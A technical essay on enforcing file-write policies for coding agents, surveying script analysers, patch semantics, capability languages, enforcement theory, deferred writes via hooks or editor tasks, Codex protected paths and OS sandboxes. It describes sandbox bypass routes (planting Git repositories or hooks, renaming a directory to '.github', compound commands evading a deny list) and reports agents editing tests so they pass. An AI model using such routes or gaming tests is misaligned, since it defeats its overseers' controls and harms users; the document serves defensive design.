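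Becker and colleagues' symbolic interpreter comes close to producing a sound write set. They proved that its result covers every state the translated script can reach within a fixed number of loop iterations. The interpreter reports runs that reach the limit separately, so a harness could refuse them. But the proof doesn't cover the translation from shell, which the researchers tested and reviewed by hand. The model also assumes that no other process interferes and that paths contain no symbolic links. An agent's workspace can easily violate both assumptions.

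CoLiS also had limited coverage. In a Debian snapshot from October 2019, 12,592 packages contained 28,814 scripts, and CoLiS could translate 77% of those it parsed. The researchers then tried nine scenarios per package, such as installing or removing it. CoLiS completed 40% of the 113,328 scenarios and partially completed another 12%. Commands or options that it didn't support caused 71% of the failures.

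These scripts were also surprisingly simple. They averaged 15 lines, none contained a recursive function, and only 3,008 had a variable whose value changed. Agents often write short scripts too, but nobody has shown that their scripts are this regular, and an attacker who controls the agent can deliberately write irregular ones.

The project was more successful at finding bugs. Becker and colleagues reported 152, of which developers had fixed 96. A later paper, *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*, reports that more than two-thirds of the bugs had been fixed. But most of the 152 were found by simpler checks. Text analysis found 95, and symbolic execution found only five.

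In 2025, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues proposed a more ambitious combination of analysis and monitoring. A symbolic analysis would follow the script, using a library that describes the effects of each external command. To build the library, a language model would turn manuals into formal descriptions of how each command may be called, and other software would then run the command in many test environments and record what it did. Where the analysis was inconclusive, a monitor would watch the script run and stop it before a dangerous action.

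One of the paper's examples is close to what a harness needs. A user who downloads an installation script would first pass it through a checker to confirm that it won't read or change a chosen directory. The checker would prove as much as it could before the script starts and leave the rest to the monitor. The paper outlines this design but doesn't evaluate it. The hard part for enforcement is the monitor, which has to catch everything the analysis missed.

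*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, a working system that looks for destructive mistakes in shell scripts. The researchers tested it on 61 scripts with 116 documented bugs, including the one in Steam. SaSh found 115 of the bugs, 97 of them within a second, and reported none of them in the corrected scripts. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the text, found 42. The researchers had derived their categories of bugs from these same scripts, so the result probably overstates how well SaSh does on other scripts. Better evidence is that SaSh found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes.

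SaSh is deliberately unsound. Almost any script can do damage in some unusual situation, so a tool that considered them all would warn about almost every script. SaSh instead assumes that things mostly go well, and reports bugs that occur even then. The table compares its simplifications with those of the two earlier tools:

| | Smoosh, symbolic mode | CoLiS | SaSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | Follows one | Follows all within its limits | Follows both sides of explicit conditions, if time allows |
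| Loops | Continues until a step limit | Stops at a fixed limit and reports such runs separately | Follows three rounds by default, or all if the list is known |
| Variables | May be unknown | Must be known | May be unknown, with a known beginning, ending and number of words |
| Commands without a description | Can't run external programs | Abandons that part of the analysis | Assumes they have no effects |
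| Filesystem | Directories and names, without contents | A tree, without links in paths | A flat list of paths |

How SaSh treats unknown commands matters most for a filesystem policy. If a harness used SaSh to compute Ŵ, a script with only one command, which SaSh had no description of, would have an empty Ŵ. The empty set is a subset of A, so the harness would accept the script whatever it wrote. A sound checker would have to assume that the command may write any file, and refuse the script. SaSh's choice is sensible for a developer who wants a short list of likely bugs, but it would let an attacker get past a harness easily. A harness could still use SaSh to warn about mistakes, as long as it didn't treat the absence of a warning as permission.

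### Effects and purposes

The one bug SaSh missed was in a script that installs a Debian system in a directory chosen by the user. With a certain option, the script printed a list of packages and then deleted that directory. SaSh could have predicted the deletion, but scripts are often meant to delete a directory that the user has named. This deletion was a bug only because a user who asks for a list of packages doesn't expect the script to delete anything.

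No computed write set, however accurate, can make this distinction. If Ŵ contains only `src/cart.py`, the script may be correcting Ana's rounding error or making the shop charge her customers twice. Her earlier patch also changed the expected price in a test from 2.67 to 2.68, which is correct if the shop rounds half a cent up. But Zhong and colleagues found agents that changed tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program, and the list of affected files can be the same in both cases.

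The reverse mistake is to infer a script's effects from its apparent purpose. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 routine tasks, such as running a build or a formatter, in which the command also destroyed files. In three of the tasks, the command was a single readable script in a project of at most 26 lines. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI all ran these scripts and lost the files. Codex was the exception, because its sandbox interrupted the command and the harness asked the user whether to run it outside the sandbox. The models could have found the destructive code by reading the scripts, but the commands had ordinary names and nothing prompted them to look. Claude Code and Copilot were running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may well be more careful.

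In a second round, an experimental filesystem called YoloFS gave Claude Code a list of the changed files after each command. In three of the 11 tasks, the list was accurate but Claude Code still accepted the destructive changes because it misjudged their purpose. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another directory and deleted the original, which Claude Code treated as a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script overwrote `.env` and another settings file with default values, which Claude Code treated as safe. In the third, it accepted reset settings as expected corrections.

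Ana's policy would have prevented the loss of `.env` without any judgement about purpose, because `.env` is outside A. It would have allowed the deployment script to delete `src`, which the agent is free to change. A reviewer would have to know that Ana wanted to keep her source code to object to that deletion.

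## Can edits be written in a form whose effects are predictable?

A checker can't reliably predict what a script will write, because the script can calculate its paths as it runs. A harness can avoid this by accepting only edits in a more limited form, but then the agent can't do everything a script can. A patch is the most limited form in common use. It can't calculate anything, but a checker still has to make several assumptions to get a sound write set from it.

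### Five premises for a patch

Suppose the checker parses a patch into operations o₁ to oₙ and works out which files each will write, given the disk as the earlier operations leave it. The computed write set Ŵ then contains the actual write set W if five premises hold:

1. One parser: the program that applies the patch performs the operations that the checker found, in the same order, and stops if one fails.
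2. Links resolved: for each operation, the checker finds every name of the file that the path reaches, including names that arise from symbolic links, hard links and mounts.
3. No concurrent change: nothing else changes where the paths lead before the last write.
4. No triggered programs: no other program writes files in response to the patch.
5. Nothing extra: the applier writes no files beyond those that the operations require.

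Premises 1 and 5 imply that every write the applier makes belongs to one of the operations. Premises 2 and 3 imply that the checker has found the files each operation reaches. Premise 4 excludes writes by anyone else, so W ⊆ Ŵ.

If the checker and the applier parse an edit differently, the checker may approve the wrong paths. Command filters can fail in the same way. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a March 2026 report that Claude Code checked only the first part of a compound command against its deny list, although the shell ran all of it. The applier should also stop when an operation fails, because later operations may depend on it. If it fails to remove a symbolic link and continues, its next write may go through that link.

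A check that doesn't resolve links would treat `logs/today.txt` as a file in Ana's project. Even if the check resolves the path correctly, a concurrent change, such as one made by her deployment script, could redirect it. Files that the patch never mentions may also be written if her editor reformats the whole project whenever a source file changes, or if the patch tool saves backups or rejected hunks.

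Some of these premises are harder to satisfy than others. A harness developer can ensure that there is only one parser and that the applier is well behaved by writing both. Hard links and concurrent changes are more difficult to handle. Whether a write triggers another program depends on what else is running on Ana's machine, which the patch doesn't show.

This predictability requires giving up computation. A script can rename a function in 200 files with a short loop, but a patch has to contain every changed line. A patch also can't read a file and vary its edits based on the contents.

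Some languages are less restrictive. *SPA* (2026) describes a small language for agents' plans, which can read data, branch, loop and call tools. The language doesn't allow arbitrary computation in conditions or expressions in tool arguments, so a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. SPA checks where information flows, not which files change, but the same restrictions would help a checker determine a plan's write set, because a plan that can't assemble a path from pieces has to take it from somewhere the checker can examine.

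### Handles instead of names

Another approach is to allow a program any computation but limit the files it can reach. Normally, a script that Ana starts can open any file she can by giving its path. Security researchers call this ambient authority. In an object-capability system, code needs a capability to use a resource. A capability is a value that identifies the resource and carries permission to use it. Code can't construct one from a string, and must either receive it or derive it from one it already holds.

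WASI, the system interface for WebAssembly, works this way. WebAssembly is a compiled format for programs that run inside a host program called the runtime. According to WASI's *Security*, a program starts with no access to the outside world. In the first version of the interface, the runtime opens certain directories in advance and gives the program their descriptors. The program can't request any others.

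In WASI, every operation on a path takes a directory handle and a relative path. WASI forbids absolute paths and rejects any path that leaves the directory through `..`, even if the path later returns to it. The runtime checks symbolic links at each access, so it doesn't matter who created them or when. The designers intended these rules to hold while other processes rename and delete files. Another process may still change which file inside the directory the program reaches, but it can't redirect a write outside the directory. This guarantee is weaker than premise 3 but often sufficient.

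If G is the set of directories that the program may write to, the harness can use

Ŵ = everything under the directories in G

without reading the program at all. Ana can't hand over `/home/ana/shop`, because that would include `.git` and `.env`. She could instead provide `src`, `tests` and `build`. The runtime Wasmtime lets the host make each directory read-only or read-write, so a program could also read `docs` without being able to change it. Ŵ would be much larger than W, but it would lie inside A, the set of files Ana's policy permits. The program would lose the ability to create a file at the top level of the project, which her policy allows.

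WASI's scheme corresponds to `RESOLVE_BENEATH` on Linux and has the same gaps for hard links and mounts. WASI's documentation describes its sandboxing as stronger than typical operating-system process isolation. That is true only if the runtime has no serious bugs, because the runtime has ambient authority and a program that broke out of it could reach whatever the runtime can.

Starting with the second version of WASI, a program's binary also lists the interfaces it needs. A harness can check this list before running the program. If the filesystem isn't listed, the program can't access it, so Ŵ is empty. If the filesystem is listed, the harness still has to choose G, because the list doesn't include the directories the program will use.

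### Types that record what code can use

WASI stops a forbidden access when the program attempts it. A compiler can detect some of these accesses before the program runs if the language's types record effects such as writing a file.

In Haskell, an expression's type shows whether it can read or write files. An expression of type `Int` can only produce a whole number, and file access requires a type that includes `IO`. Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, a Haskell library in which a developer states the type that the agent's program must have. If the required type is `Int` and the model writes a program that would delete files before returning a number, the compiler rejects it before it runs.

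For file access, ELBA offers a type called `RIO`, whose operations accept a `Path` capability instead of a string. The agent's program receives a `Path` for one directory and can narrow it to a file inside. When it does, the library follows any symbolic links and rejects a result outside the directory. Keeping the program inside the directory therefore depends on a runtime check as well as the type. If a `Path` stores the resolved name instead of an open descriptor, that name could still come to refer to a different file between the check and its use.

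Scala 3's experimental capture checking records individual capabilities in types. A function of type `String ->{cart} Unit` takes text, returns no useful value and may use the capability `cart`. The set in braces is an overestimate, like a sound checker's Ŵ. The compiler rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't declare.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use this feature in TACIT, a server to which existing harnesses can connect. The agent submits Scala code, and the server compiles it before running it. An edit to Ana's cart could look like this:

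```
requestFileSystem("/home/ana/shop/src") {
  val cart = access("/home/ana/shop/src/cart.py")
  cart.write(corrected)
}
```

The block receives a capability for `src`, which expires when the block ends. The compiler would reject an attempt to return a function that could write to `cart` later. It doesn't calculate which paths the code will pass to `access`, so TACIT checks them at run time and raises an error for any path outside `src`. The agent's code also names the directory to be accessed, so something other than the type checker has to decide whether to grant that access.

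### Can agents work in these languages?

Models have been trained on little Scala with capture checking, so they may write it badly. The results so far are mixed. The table compares agents that wrote typed code with agents that called tools directly. For ELBA, it compares runs with and without security policies.

| System | Tasks | Model | Typed code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | SWE-bench Lite: 300 real software issues | MiniMax M2.5 | 41.7% | 43.3% |
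| TACIT | τ²-bench: airline customer service | MiniMax M2.5 | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| TACIT | τ²-bench: retail customer service | MiniMax M2.5 | 77.5% | 75.1% |
| LACUNA | τ²-bench: 392 customer service tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| LACUNA | τ²-bench: the same 392 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| ELBA | AgentDojo: 21 office messaging tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 of 21 | 18 of 21 without policies |

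Only SWE-bench Lite involves repairing code in a repository. The difference there is five issues out of 300, too small to show that typed code made the agent worse. However, the agent could also call shell operations, and the guarantee from Scala's types doesn't cover programs started that way.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system from the same laboratory, which checks each piece of generated Scala against the program around it. Its score of 76.0% is 14 percentage points lower than that of ordinary tool calling, though the paper calls the two "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code on the retail tasks. For the weaker Gemini model, rejections ranged from 3.2% on retail to 89% on telecom. How much a strict language hinders a model evidently depends a great deal on how well the model can program, so it should hinder stronger models less.

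ELBA scored lower because the policies themselves blocked legitimate work by restricting what an agent could do after reading untrusted data. Compiler errors were rare, and only 0.26% of runs exhausted their retries. When Zhou and colleagues forced agents to obey injected instructions, the policies stopped all 735 attacks per model, while up to 42% succeeded without them. But agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks with the policies, compared with 67% to 76% without. Policies about information, like these, are harder to satisfy than a path rule. Zhou and colleagues didn't benchmark ELBA's filesystem limits.

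TACIT's main security test also concerned secrets. Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials for each of two models, most of them with injected instructions. No secret reached the agent's output when the types protected it. Without that protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. The test didn't measure whether agents wrote to forbidden files.

All these guarantees depend on trusted software, in TACIT's case the Scala compiler, the runtime and its own library, whose reusable part is about 1,000 lines long. TACIT also has to forbid features such as reflection and unchecked type casts, which could hide the use of a capability. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet for the restricted version of Scala that TACIT gives to agents.

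Zhou and colleagues prove a narrower result for ELBA's design. They replace each call to an agent with an ordinary program that queries the model, type-checks the code it returns and runs that code. The replacement has the same type and makes the same tool calls, so any property that the language ensures for all well-typed programs also holds when a model writes part of the code. The proof does not rule out errors in the file library, such as resolving a path incorrectly.

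### Before the run or during it

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, relies more heavily on checks at run time. According to Odersky and colleagues, its agent writes programs in a subset of Python that doesn't let it define functions. A special interpreter runs them and tracks where each value came from, so before a tool call it can check whether the policy allows that tool to receive those values. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even this subset inherits Python features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops.

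The timing of a check matters when a program violates the policy halfway through. Suppose a program updates five files in `src` and then tries to write to `.env`. A run-time check protects `.env` but leaves the five changes in place. If a compiler finds the problem before the program runs, no files change. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns a value of the wrong type. LACUNA rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. But the compiler doesn't check paths, so a program that compiles can still fail when it tries to write to `.env`.

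*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires the agent to supply a proof that each tool call will preserve certain conditions, and the call doesn't run without an acceptable proof. No algorithm can find such proofs in every case, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If the agent can't find a proof for one action, it can choose a simpler one. The proof relies on a model of everything each tool may do. That model can be short for an edit tool, but for `make` it would have to cover whatever the project's build file runs.

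### Which policies can each kind of check enforce?

The choice between checking before and during a run also has a theoretical side. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), examined monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before a violation. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if:

- each execution complies or fails independently of what other executions would do;
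- an execution that has violated the policy can't become acceptable by continuing;
- every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies with these features are called safety properties. W ⊆ A is one, because the first write outside A violates it and no later step can undo that. "The project must compile when the agent has finished" isn't one, because later edits can repair a broken project. "The contents of `.env` must not influence what the agent writes in `src`" isn't one either, because checking it requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it would have written if `.env` had been different.

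*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other methods, static checks and rewriters. A static check accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A rewriter changes the program before it runs so that it always complies, while preserving the behaviour of programs that already complied.

| Method | Policies it can enforce exactly | Example for a script in Ana's project |
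|---|---|---|
| Static check | Those that an algorithm can decide for every program | The script stops within 100 steps |
| Run-time monitor | Many safety properties, including some that no static check can decide | The script never writes to `.env` |
| Program rewriting | Nearly all statically decidable policies, and some that no monitor can enforce | The script behaves as if `.env` didn't exist |

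The `.env` rule has the same form as one of Hamlen and colleagues' examples, in which a program must never write to the boot sector of a disk. No static check can decide this for every program, but a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program when it is about to write there. A static check can still enforce a stricter policy, such as "the script uses no file capability except the one for `src`", but it will reject some harmless scripts, as the typed languages do.

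A rewriter could make a script behave as if `.env` didn't exist by removing that name from every directory listing the script receives. It wouldn't have to determine whether the original script would have reacted to the name. A harness could also use rewriting to insert a check before each write in a script, but the checks wouldn't cover writes by compiled programs that the script starts.

In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker extended Schneider's analysis to monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, instead of only stopping the program. Such a monitor could refuse one forbidden write and let the rest of a build continue, although the build might fail without that file.

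Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why enforcement can fail. The mechanism may lack the computing power to judge what it observes, or it may not observe the relevant events. A harness that reads a script before running it has the first problem. Once the script is running, the harness has the second, because the script's writes bypass it. More elaborate analysis may reduce the first problem but not the second.

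### Compilers, package managers and tests

Ana's agent also has to run her tests, install packages and perhaps compile code, and no one will rewrite all those tools in Haskell or Scala. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent in ELBA doesn't need a separate interpreter because it can already compute in Haskell. That works for sorting a bibliography, but the agent has to run Python to find out whether Ana's Python shop works.

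Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT's static guarantee does not cover external programs, so protection there depends on which commands the agent may run. They suggest allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt`, a Scala build tool, is a poor choice because it runs code from the project's own build files, which the agent may be able to edit.

One reply is to restrict only the editing step, so that the agent would change source files through patches or typed tools and use the shell for everything else. *Tether* (2026) illustrates the advantage of typed tools with a monitoring rule against uploading a file copied from a confidential one, unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. The rule can be stated directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but it can only be approximated if the agent uses a shell, because each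 event is then a command string.

This enforces Ana's policy only if the agent can't make the same edits through the shell.

The other reply is to run the old tools in a sandbox, which Odersky and colleagues also recommend. A sandbox usually gives a process a fixed set of directories, while a program in a capability language can pass a narrower capability to each part of its work. The fixed set is often good enough for a test runner.

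The two replies work best together. Ana's harness could accept edits to `src` and `tests` through a patch tool and run shell commands in a sandbox where those directories are read-only and only `build` is writable. Her tests would run normally if they wrote their output to `build`. A code formatter would fail because it rewrites source files, and so would a package manager that records installed versions in the project's root directory. Ana could grant such commands more access for a single run, or the harness could run them on a copy and turn the differences into a patch. Each exception takes some work to set up, and an agent that relies mainly on the shell will need them often.

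## What if an allowed edit causes other files to be written later?

Suppose Ana's tests leave sample files behind, and she asks the agent to make the tests delete them. The agent adds a clean-up step to `tests/test_export.py` but gets the directory wrong. Her policy allows the edit, and the patch changes only that file. The next morning, Ana runs the tests in her own terminal, and the clean-up step deletes the sales reports in `/home/ana/exports`.

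The harness had computed the patch's write set correctly. The deletion was a deferred write, a write that another program makes later because of content the policy let the agent put in a file. If the agent had run the tests in a sandbox limited to the project, the operating system would have blocked the deletion, but Ana's terminal has no such limits.

Many programs on a developer's machine act on project files with wider permissions than the agent has. According to Zed, its sandbox doesn't cover the editor itself, language servers (programs that analyse code for the editor), extensions, tasks or ordinary terminal tabs. Such a program may act on the agent's edit within a fraction of a second, if an editor reformats each file as soon as it changes, or many months later, if the agent edited a script that Ana runs once a year.

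The flaw that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code 2.1.64 let a sandboxed process choose only where an outside program would write, whereas a deferred write lets the agent supply the instructions that an outside program follows.

### Why the harness doesn't simply check the later writes

Let D be the files that other programs later write because of the patch. The harness checks only the patch's own write set W. To cover the later effects as well, it would have to check that

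W ∪ D ⊆ A.

The harness can't compute D in general, because a test is as hard to predict as any other script. Computing D would also require knowing which programs Ana will start, with which settings and on which machine.

The condition is also too strict, because a harness that required D ⊆ A would reject the rounding fix. Ana's deployment script copies the finished shop to `/var/www/shop`, which is outside A, so every correction to the cart changes what the script writes there, as intended.

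Practical defences therefore avoid computing D by keeping the agent from writing files that other programs treat as instructions, checking an edit before another program uses it, or limiting what that program can do.

### Names, contents and ordinary code

How well the first of these defences works depends on whether a checker can recognise the files in question.

| How a checker can recognise the file | Examples | What acts on it |
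|---|---|---|
| By a fixed name | Hooks in `.git`, `.vscode/tasks.json`, settings in `.claude`, workflows in `.github` | Git, a code editor, another agent's harness, a build service |
| By telltale contents | A directory with the parts of a Git repository or a Python environment | Git, a code editor |
| By neither | `src/cart.py`, `tests/test_export.py`, `Makefile` | The shop, the test runner, `make`, a deployment script |

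Files that can trigger later writes are easiest to handle when they have fixed names, because a path rule can list those names. For example, Git or a harness runs programs called hooks at certain moments, such as before a commit or when an agent stops. An editor can run a task from `.vscode/tasks.json` when someone opens the folder. The path rule must ignore case where the filesystem does.

Some programs identify a directory by its contents rather than its name. Commey explains that Git accepts any directory as a repository if it contains a `HEAD` file and `objects` and `refs` directories, and follows the settings stored there. A rule that protects only `.git` therefore misses a repository with another name. Editors find Python virtual environments (directories with their own interpreter and packages) in a similar way, and may run the interpreter they find.

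Ordinary code has nothing distinctive for a rule to match. A rule could name `Makefile`, but it couldn't distinguish harmful changes from the ones Ana wants the agent to make. Denying all edits to source files, tests and build files would prevent a coding agent from doing most of its work.

The classification also depends on which programs are installed. On most machines `.envrc` is inert text, but if Ana uses the tool direnv, her shell loads the file whenever she enters the directory, once she has approved its contents. A harness can't list a machine's dangerous files without knowing which programs run on it.

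### Whose job is it to prevent this?

According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar Security disclosed seven weaknesses, mostly of this kind, in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity in July 2026. Most of the vendors released fixes, but Google left its two findings unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit. The researchers replied that developers trust malicious projects every day.

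The harness is arguably not to blame. A malicious project can contain an editor task before any agent opens it, and the editor will run that task if the user trusts the folder. Commey's threat model excludes such files when the developer's tools run them without any action by the agent.

The case is weaker when the agent creates the file. Ana wrote the shop herself and, years ago, told her editor to trust its folder. If injected instructions lead the agent to add a task there, her earlier decision covers a file that didn't exist at the time. The editor is unlikely to prompt her again, but the harness handles the write and can stop it.

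### Protected paths in Codex

Codex protects a few directories inside an otherwise writable project, and its developers extended the list case by case. Bolin's *make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt* made `.git` read-only in the macOS sandbox if it was a directory. He noted that Codex should also consider projects in which `.git` is a file. In a Git worktree, for example, that file only points to the real Git directory, so protecting it alone would leave Git's actual settings writable. A later change, *if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, added `.codex`, which contains the project's Codex settings, to the list.

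OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the list for the default sandbox:

| Path | Condition for protection |
|---|---|
| `.git` | Applies to a directory or a file |
| The Git directory to which a `.git` file points | Applies wherever the file leads |
| `.codex` | Must exist as a directory |
| `.agents` | Must exist as a directory |

Everything below a protected directory is read-only too. The agent can't make a commit inside the sandbox, because a commit writes to `.git`, which is protected.

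According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), Codex once protected a project's `.codex` directory only if it already existed. If it didn't, the agent could create it and add a settings file without the approval that later changes required, even though the first version of that file matters as much as any later one.

OpenAI closed the gap on macOS and Linux on 26 March 2026 by protecting the path even when nothing exists there. On macOS, the sandbox now denies writes to the path itself as well as to everything below it. On Linux, Codex mounts `/dev/null` over the first missing component of the path, so a program can't create a directory there. This method doesn't suit every name, because a mount needs an existing target and a placeholder called `.git` could affect how Git looks for a repository.

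The fix was deliberately narrow. It restricts only writing, and it leaves in place any rule the user has written for exactly this path. It doesn't change whether Codex loads skills (reusable instructions for the agent) from a project whose settings the user hasn't trusted.

These defaults cover Git's and Codex's own files, so users have to add other programs' files themselves. An example profile from OpenAI makes `.devcontainer` read-only in an otherwise writable project. This directory describes the container in which an editor can run the project, so an agent that could change it might alter the limits on its own later sessions.

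### Commey's rules and handoff tests

Commey's default policy has 26 rules and covers many more programs. Some rules concern passwords and keys, and one denies all direct writes to `.git`. Others require approval for writes to files that another program may run or follow: shell scripts, `.envrc`, the workflows in `.github`, two of Git's settings files, and the settings directories of several editors and agents.

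For programs that look at a directory's contents, Commey's rules name a file that the program needs to find, such as `HEAD` for Git. An agent that can't create `HEAD` without approval can't create a repository without approval either, whatever it calls the directory. For Python environments, the rules name the settings file `pyvenv.cfg` and the interpreter in `bin`. Such rules cause few false alarms if the filename is rare in ordinary work, as `HEAD` and `pyvenv.cfg` are.

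If the agent directly asks Commey's system to write a protected file, the system holds the request for a person to review, but if a script tries to write the same file, the sandbox refuses because a running program has no way to wait for approval.

Commey tested these rules with eight "handoffs", in which the agent leaves a file for a program outside the sandbox. After each attempt to plant a repository or an environment, the test ran Git or the planted interpreter without a sandbox, as a developer would. Editor tasks and agent hooks need an interactive program, so for those Commey checked only whether the harmful file was in place.

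| What the agent tried to leave | By direct request | By script |
|---|---|---|
| A Git repository with another name | Held for review | Blocked |
| An editor task | Held for review in three tests | Blocked |
| A hook in another agent's settings | Held for review | Not tested |
| A Python environment | Not tested | Blocked |

The full system therefore blocked three handoffs and held five. All eight succeeded against a simpler system that combined an allowlist with a command sandbox. The sandbox gave programs no network access and let them write only in the workspace and a temporary directory. It failed because every handoff consisted of writing a file in the workspace.

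Commey also removed parts of the full system to see which mattered. Without the approval requirement, all five held handoffs succeeded. When he kept that requirement but removed the path rules from the script sandbox, the three blocked handoffs succeeded. A harness that applies such rules only to its edit tools would therefore leave writes through the shell tool unrestricted by them.

The comparison is weaker evidence about commercial products, because Commey modelled the command sandbox on those in existing harnesses but gave it no protected paths, which Codex has. Holding a request prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses it. Nobody answered the held requests in the tests, and Commey didn't study how accurately people judge them.

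A rule can name the right path and still miss a way to create a file there. Commey found that his sandbox protected everything below `.github` but not the directory itself, so a script could put a workflow in a directory with another name and then rename that directory to `.github`. He fixed this by stopping scripts from creating, renaming or removing any directory named in a restricting rule.

The rules also block some legitimate work. For example, Commey's system blocked a script from creating a Python environment, a routine task, partly because the rules protect the files that define one. A developer could create the environment before the session starts, but work would be interrupted whenever the agent needed a new one.

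Commey acknowledges that his rules list only the consumers he knows about. If Ana installs a program that runs some other file from her project, no rule covers that file until someone adds one. The list needs constant maintenance, as a list of dangerous commands does, although programs probably have fewer ways to recognise such files than there are commands that can write one. For a `Makefile` or a test, Commey concludes that no rule helps and that the change can be judged only by reviewing it.

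### Checks before code is pushed

A harness can also let the agent edit ordinary code freely and check the result before other machines receive it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each agent action against formal rules before it runs. FORGE records each edit, tool call and result in a graph that links an event to the earlier events it may depend on.

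In one case study, they connected FORGE to the agent in VS Code's Copilot Chat and restricted pushing, which sends commits to a shared repository. A developer can still undo an edit in the local project, but pushed code may go straight to services that build and deploy it. The policy required three scans:

- one for passwords and keys, after every edit;
- one for known vulnerabilities in other packages, after every edit to the list of packages that the project uses;
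- one for dangerous patterns in the code, after every edit.

For each kind of scan, the monitor allows a push only if every relevant edit e has a passing scan s such that

e ≺ s,

where e ≺ s means that the graph contains a path from the edit to the scan. A scan that the agent ran before the edit doesn't count. The monitor reads the result from the scanner's output, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming that a scan passed.

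In a demonstration of this with a small web application, the agent added a search page that put the visitor's text into a database query without any protection, a common mistake that can let visitors change the query. The unit tests passed because they didn't check for this mistake. When the agent tried to push, FORGE blocked the push and reported which scan was missing. The scan found the mistake, the agent corrected the query, and the push went through once all the required scans passed.

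Another rule blocks new edits when more than 1,000 changed lines haven't passed a code scan. This reveals problems before the agent has built much on top of them, though it doesn't make the push any safer. Palumbo and colleagues chose the threshold for their demonstration and expect larger projects to need a different one.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant edit. Both are difficult when the agent has a shell tool. In the case study, FORGE recognised a push by the text of the command, so it had the same weakness as a command filter. The server that receives the code could repeat the scans, and its decision wouldn't depend on how the agent made the push.

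A policy that relies on scanners also lets through any mistake they miss. Ana's clean-up step might pass all three scans, since deleting files is normal in a test and only the directory was wrong. She also ran the tests before pushing, so a check at the push would have come too late to save her sales reports.

### Limiting the program that runs later

Ana could instead run her tests in a sandbox whenever she starts them, whether or not an agent is involved. Let c₁ to cₖ be all the programs that may act on the edit later, and let Aᵢ be the set of files that the sandbox around cᵢ lets it write. Then

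D ⊆ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ.

If every Aᵢ is a subset of A, then D ⊆ A, even though nobody has computed D or read the tests. Under this condition, Ana's clean-up step would have failed with an error, and her sales reports would still exist.

This works for `Makefile` and `tests/test_export.py`, which path rules can't handle. Commey is right that only a review can establish whether such an edit is good, but a sandbox can limit the damage from a bad one. It is hard to include every program, though, and if even one terminal tab or editor extension runs outside the sandbox, that limit is no longer guaranteed.

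Commey's system limits Git in this way when the agent asks for a Git command. It fixes the repository's location so that Git can't use another repository by accident, and it sets 14 options that disable features such as hooks. A fixed list of options can't disable every program Git can start, because some of their names are defined in the repository. The sandbox around Git blocks those programs when Git tries to run them. These limits don't apply when Ana runs Git in her own terminal.

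A development container covers more programs because the agent, the tests and the editor's terminal can all run inside it. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex and recommends using one on machines that can't run Codex's Linux sandbox directly. If Ana's container includes the shop but not the rest of her home directory, a faulty test run there can't delete her sales reports. But the container doesn't protect what is inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in the container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials.

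The deployment script needs access to files outside A, so a sandbox that enforced Aᵢ ⊆ A would break it. Ana could restrict the script to `/var/www/shop`, which would protect the rest of the machine but wouldn't stop faulty cart code from charging customers twice. Someone has to review that code before the script copies it, and the harness can make this easier by keeping the agent's changes separate from the real files until Ana accepts them.

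## Can the operating system enforce the policy without reading the edit?

A program changes a file through requests to the operating system to open, rename or delete it. By then the program has worked out the path, and the system follows that path to a stored file before granting the request. A check at this point doesn't need to predict which file the program will touch, and it works the same way for a patch, a shell loop and a compiled program.

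Let B be the set of files that a sandbox lets a process write. If the sandbox works correctly, W ⊆ B for anything the process runs, so the policy holds whenever

B ⊆ A.

Nobody has to compute Ŵ, but B should be close to A, because the sandbox blocks permitted work in any part of A that B leaves out. Ana's policy makes this harder. Her project is writable except for `.git` and `.env`, and operating systems differ in how well their rules can express such exceptions.

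### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux security feature, available since version 5.13, that lets an ordinary process restrict itself. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the process first lists the kinds of access to control, such as creating, writing and deleting files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then denies all of them except where a rule grants them. Each rule covers either a single file or a directory and everything below it. The process identifies the directory by an open file descriptor, so later replacing the directory with a symbolic link doesn't redirect the rule.

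Every process started afterwards inherits the restrictions, and none can remove them. A process can add further layers of rules, up to 16 in total, and the kernel allows an access only if every layer grants it.

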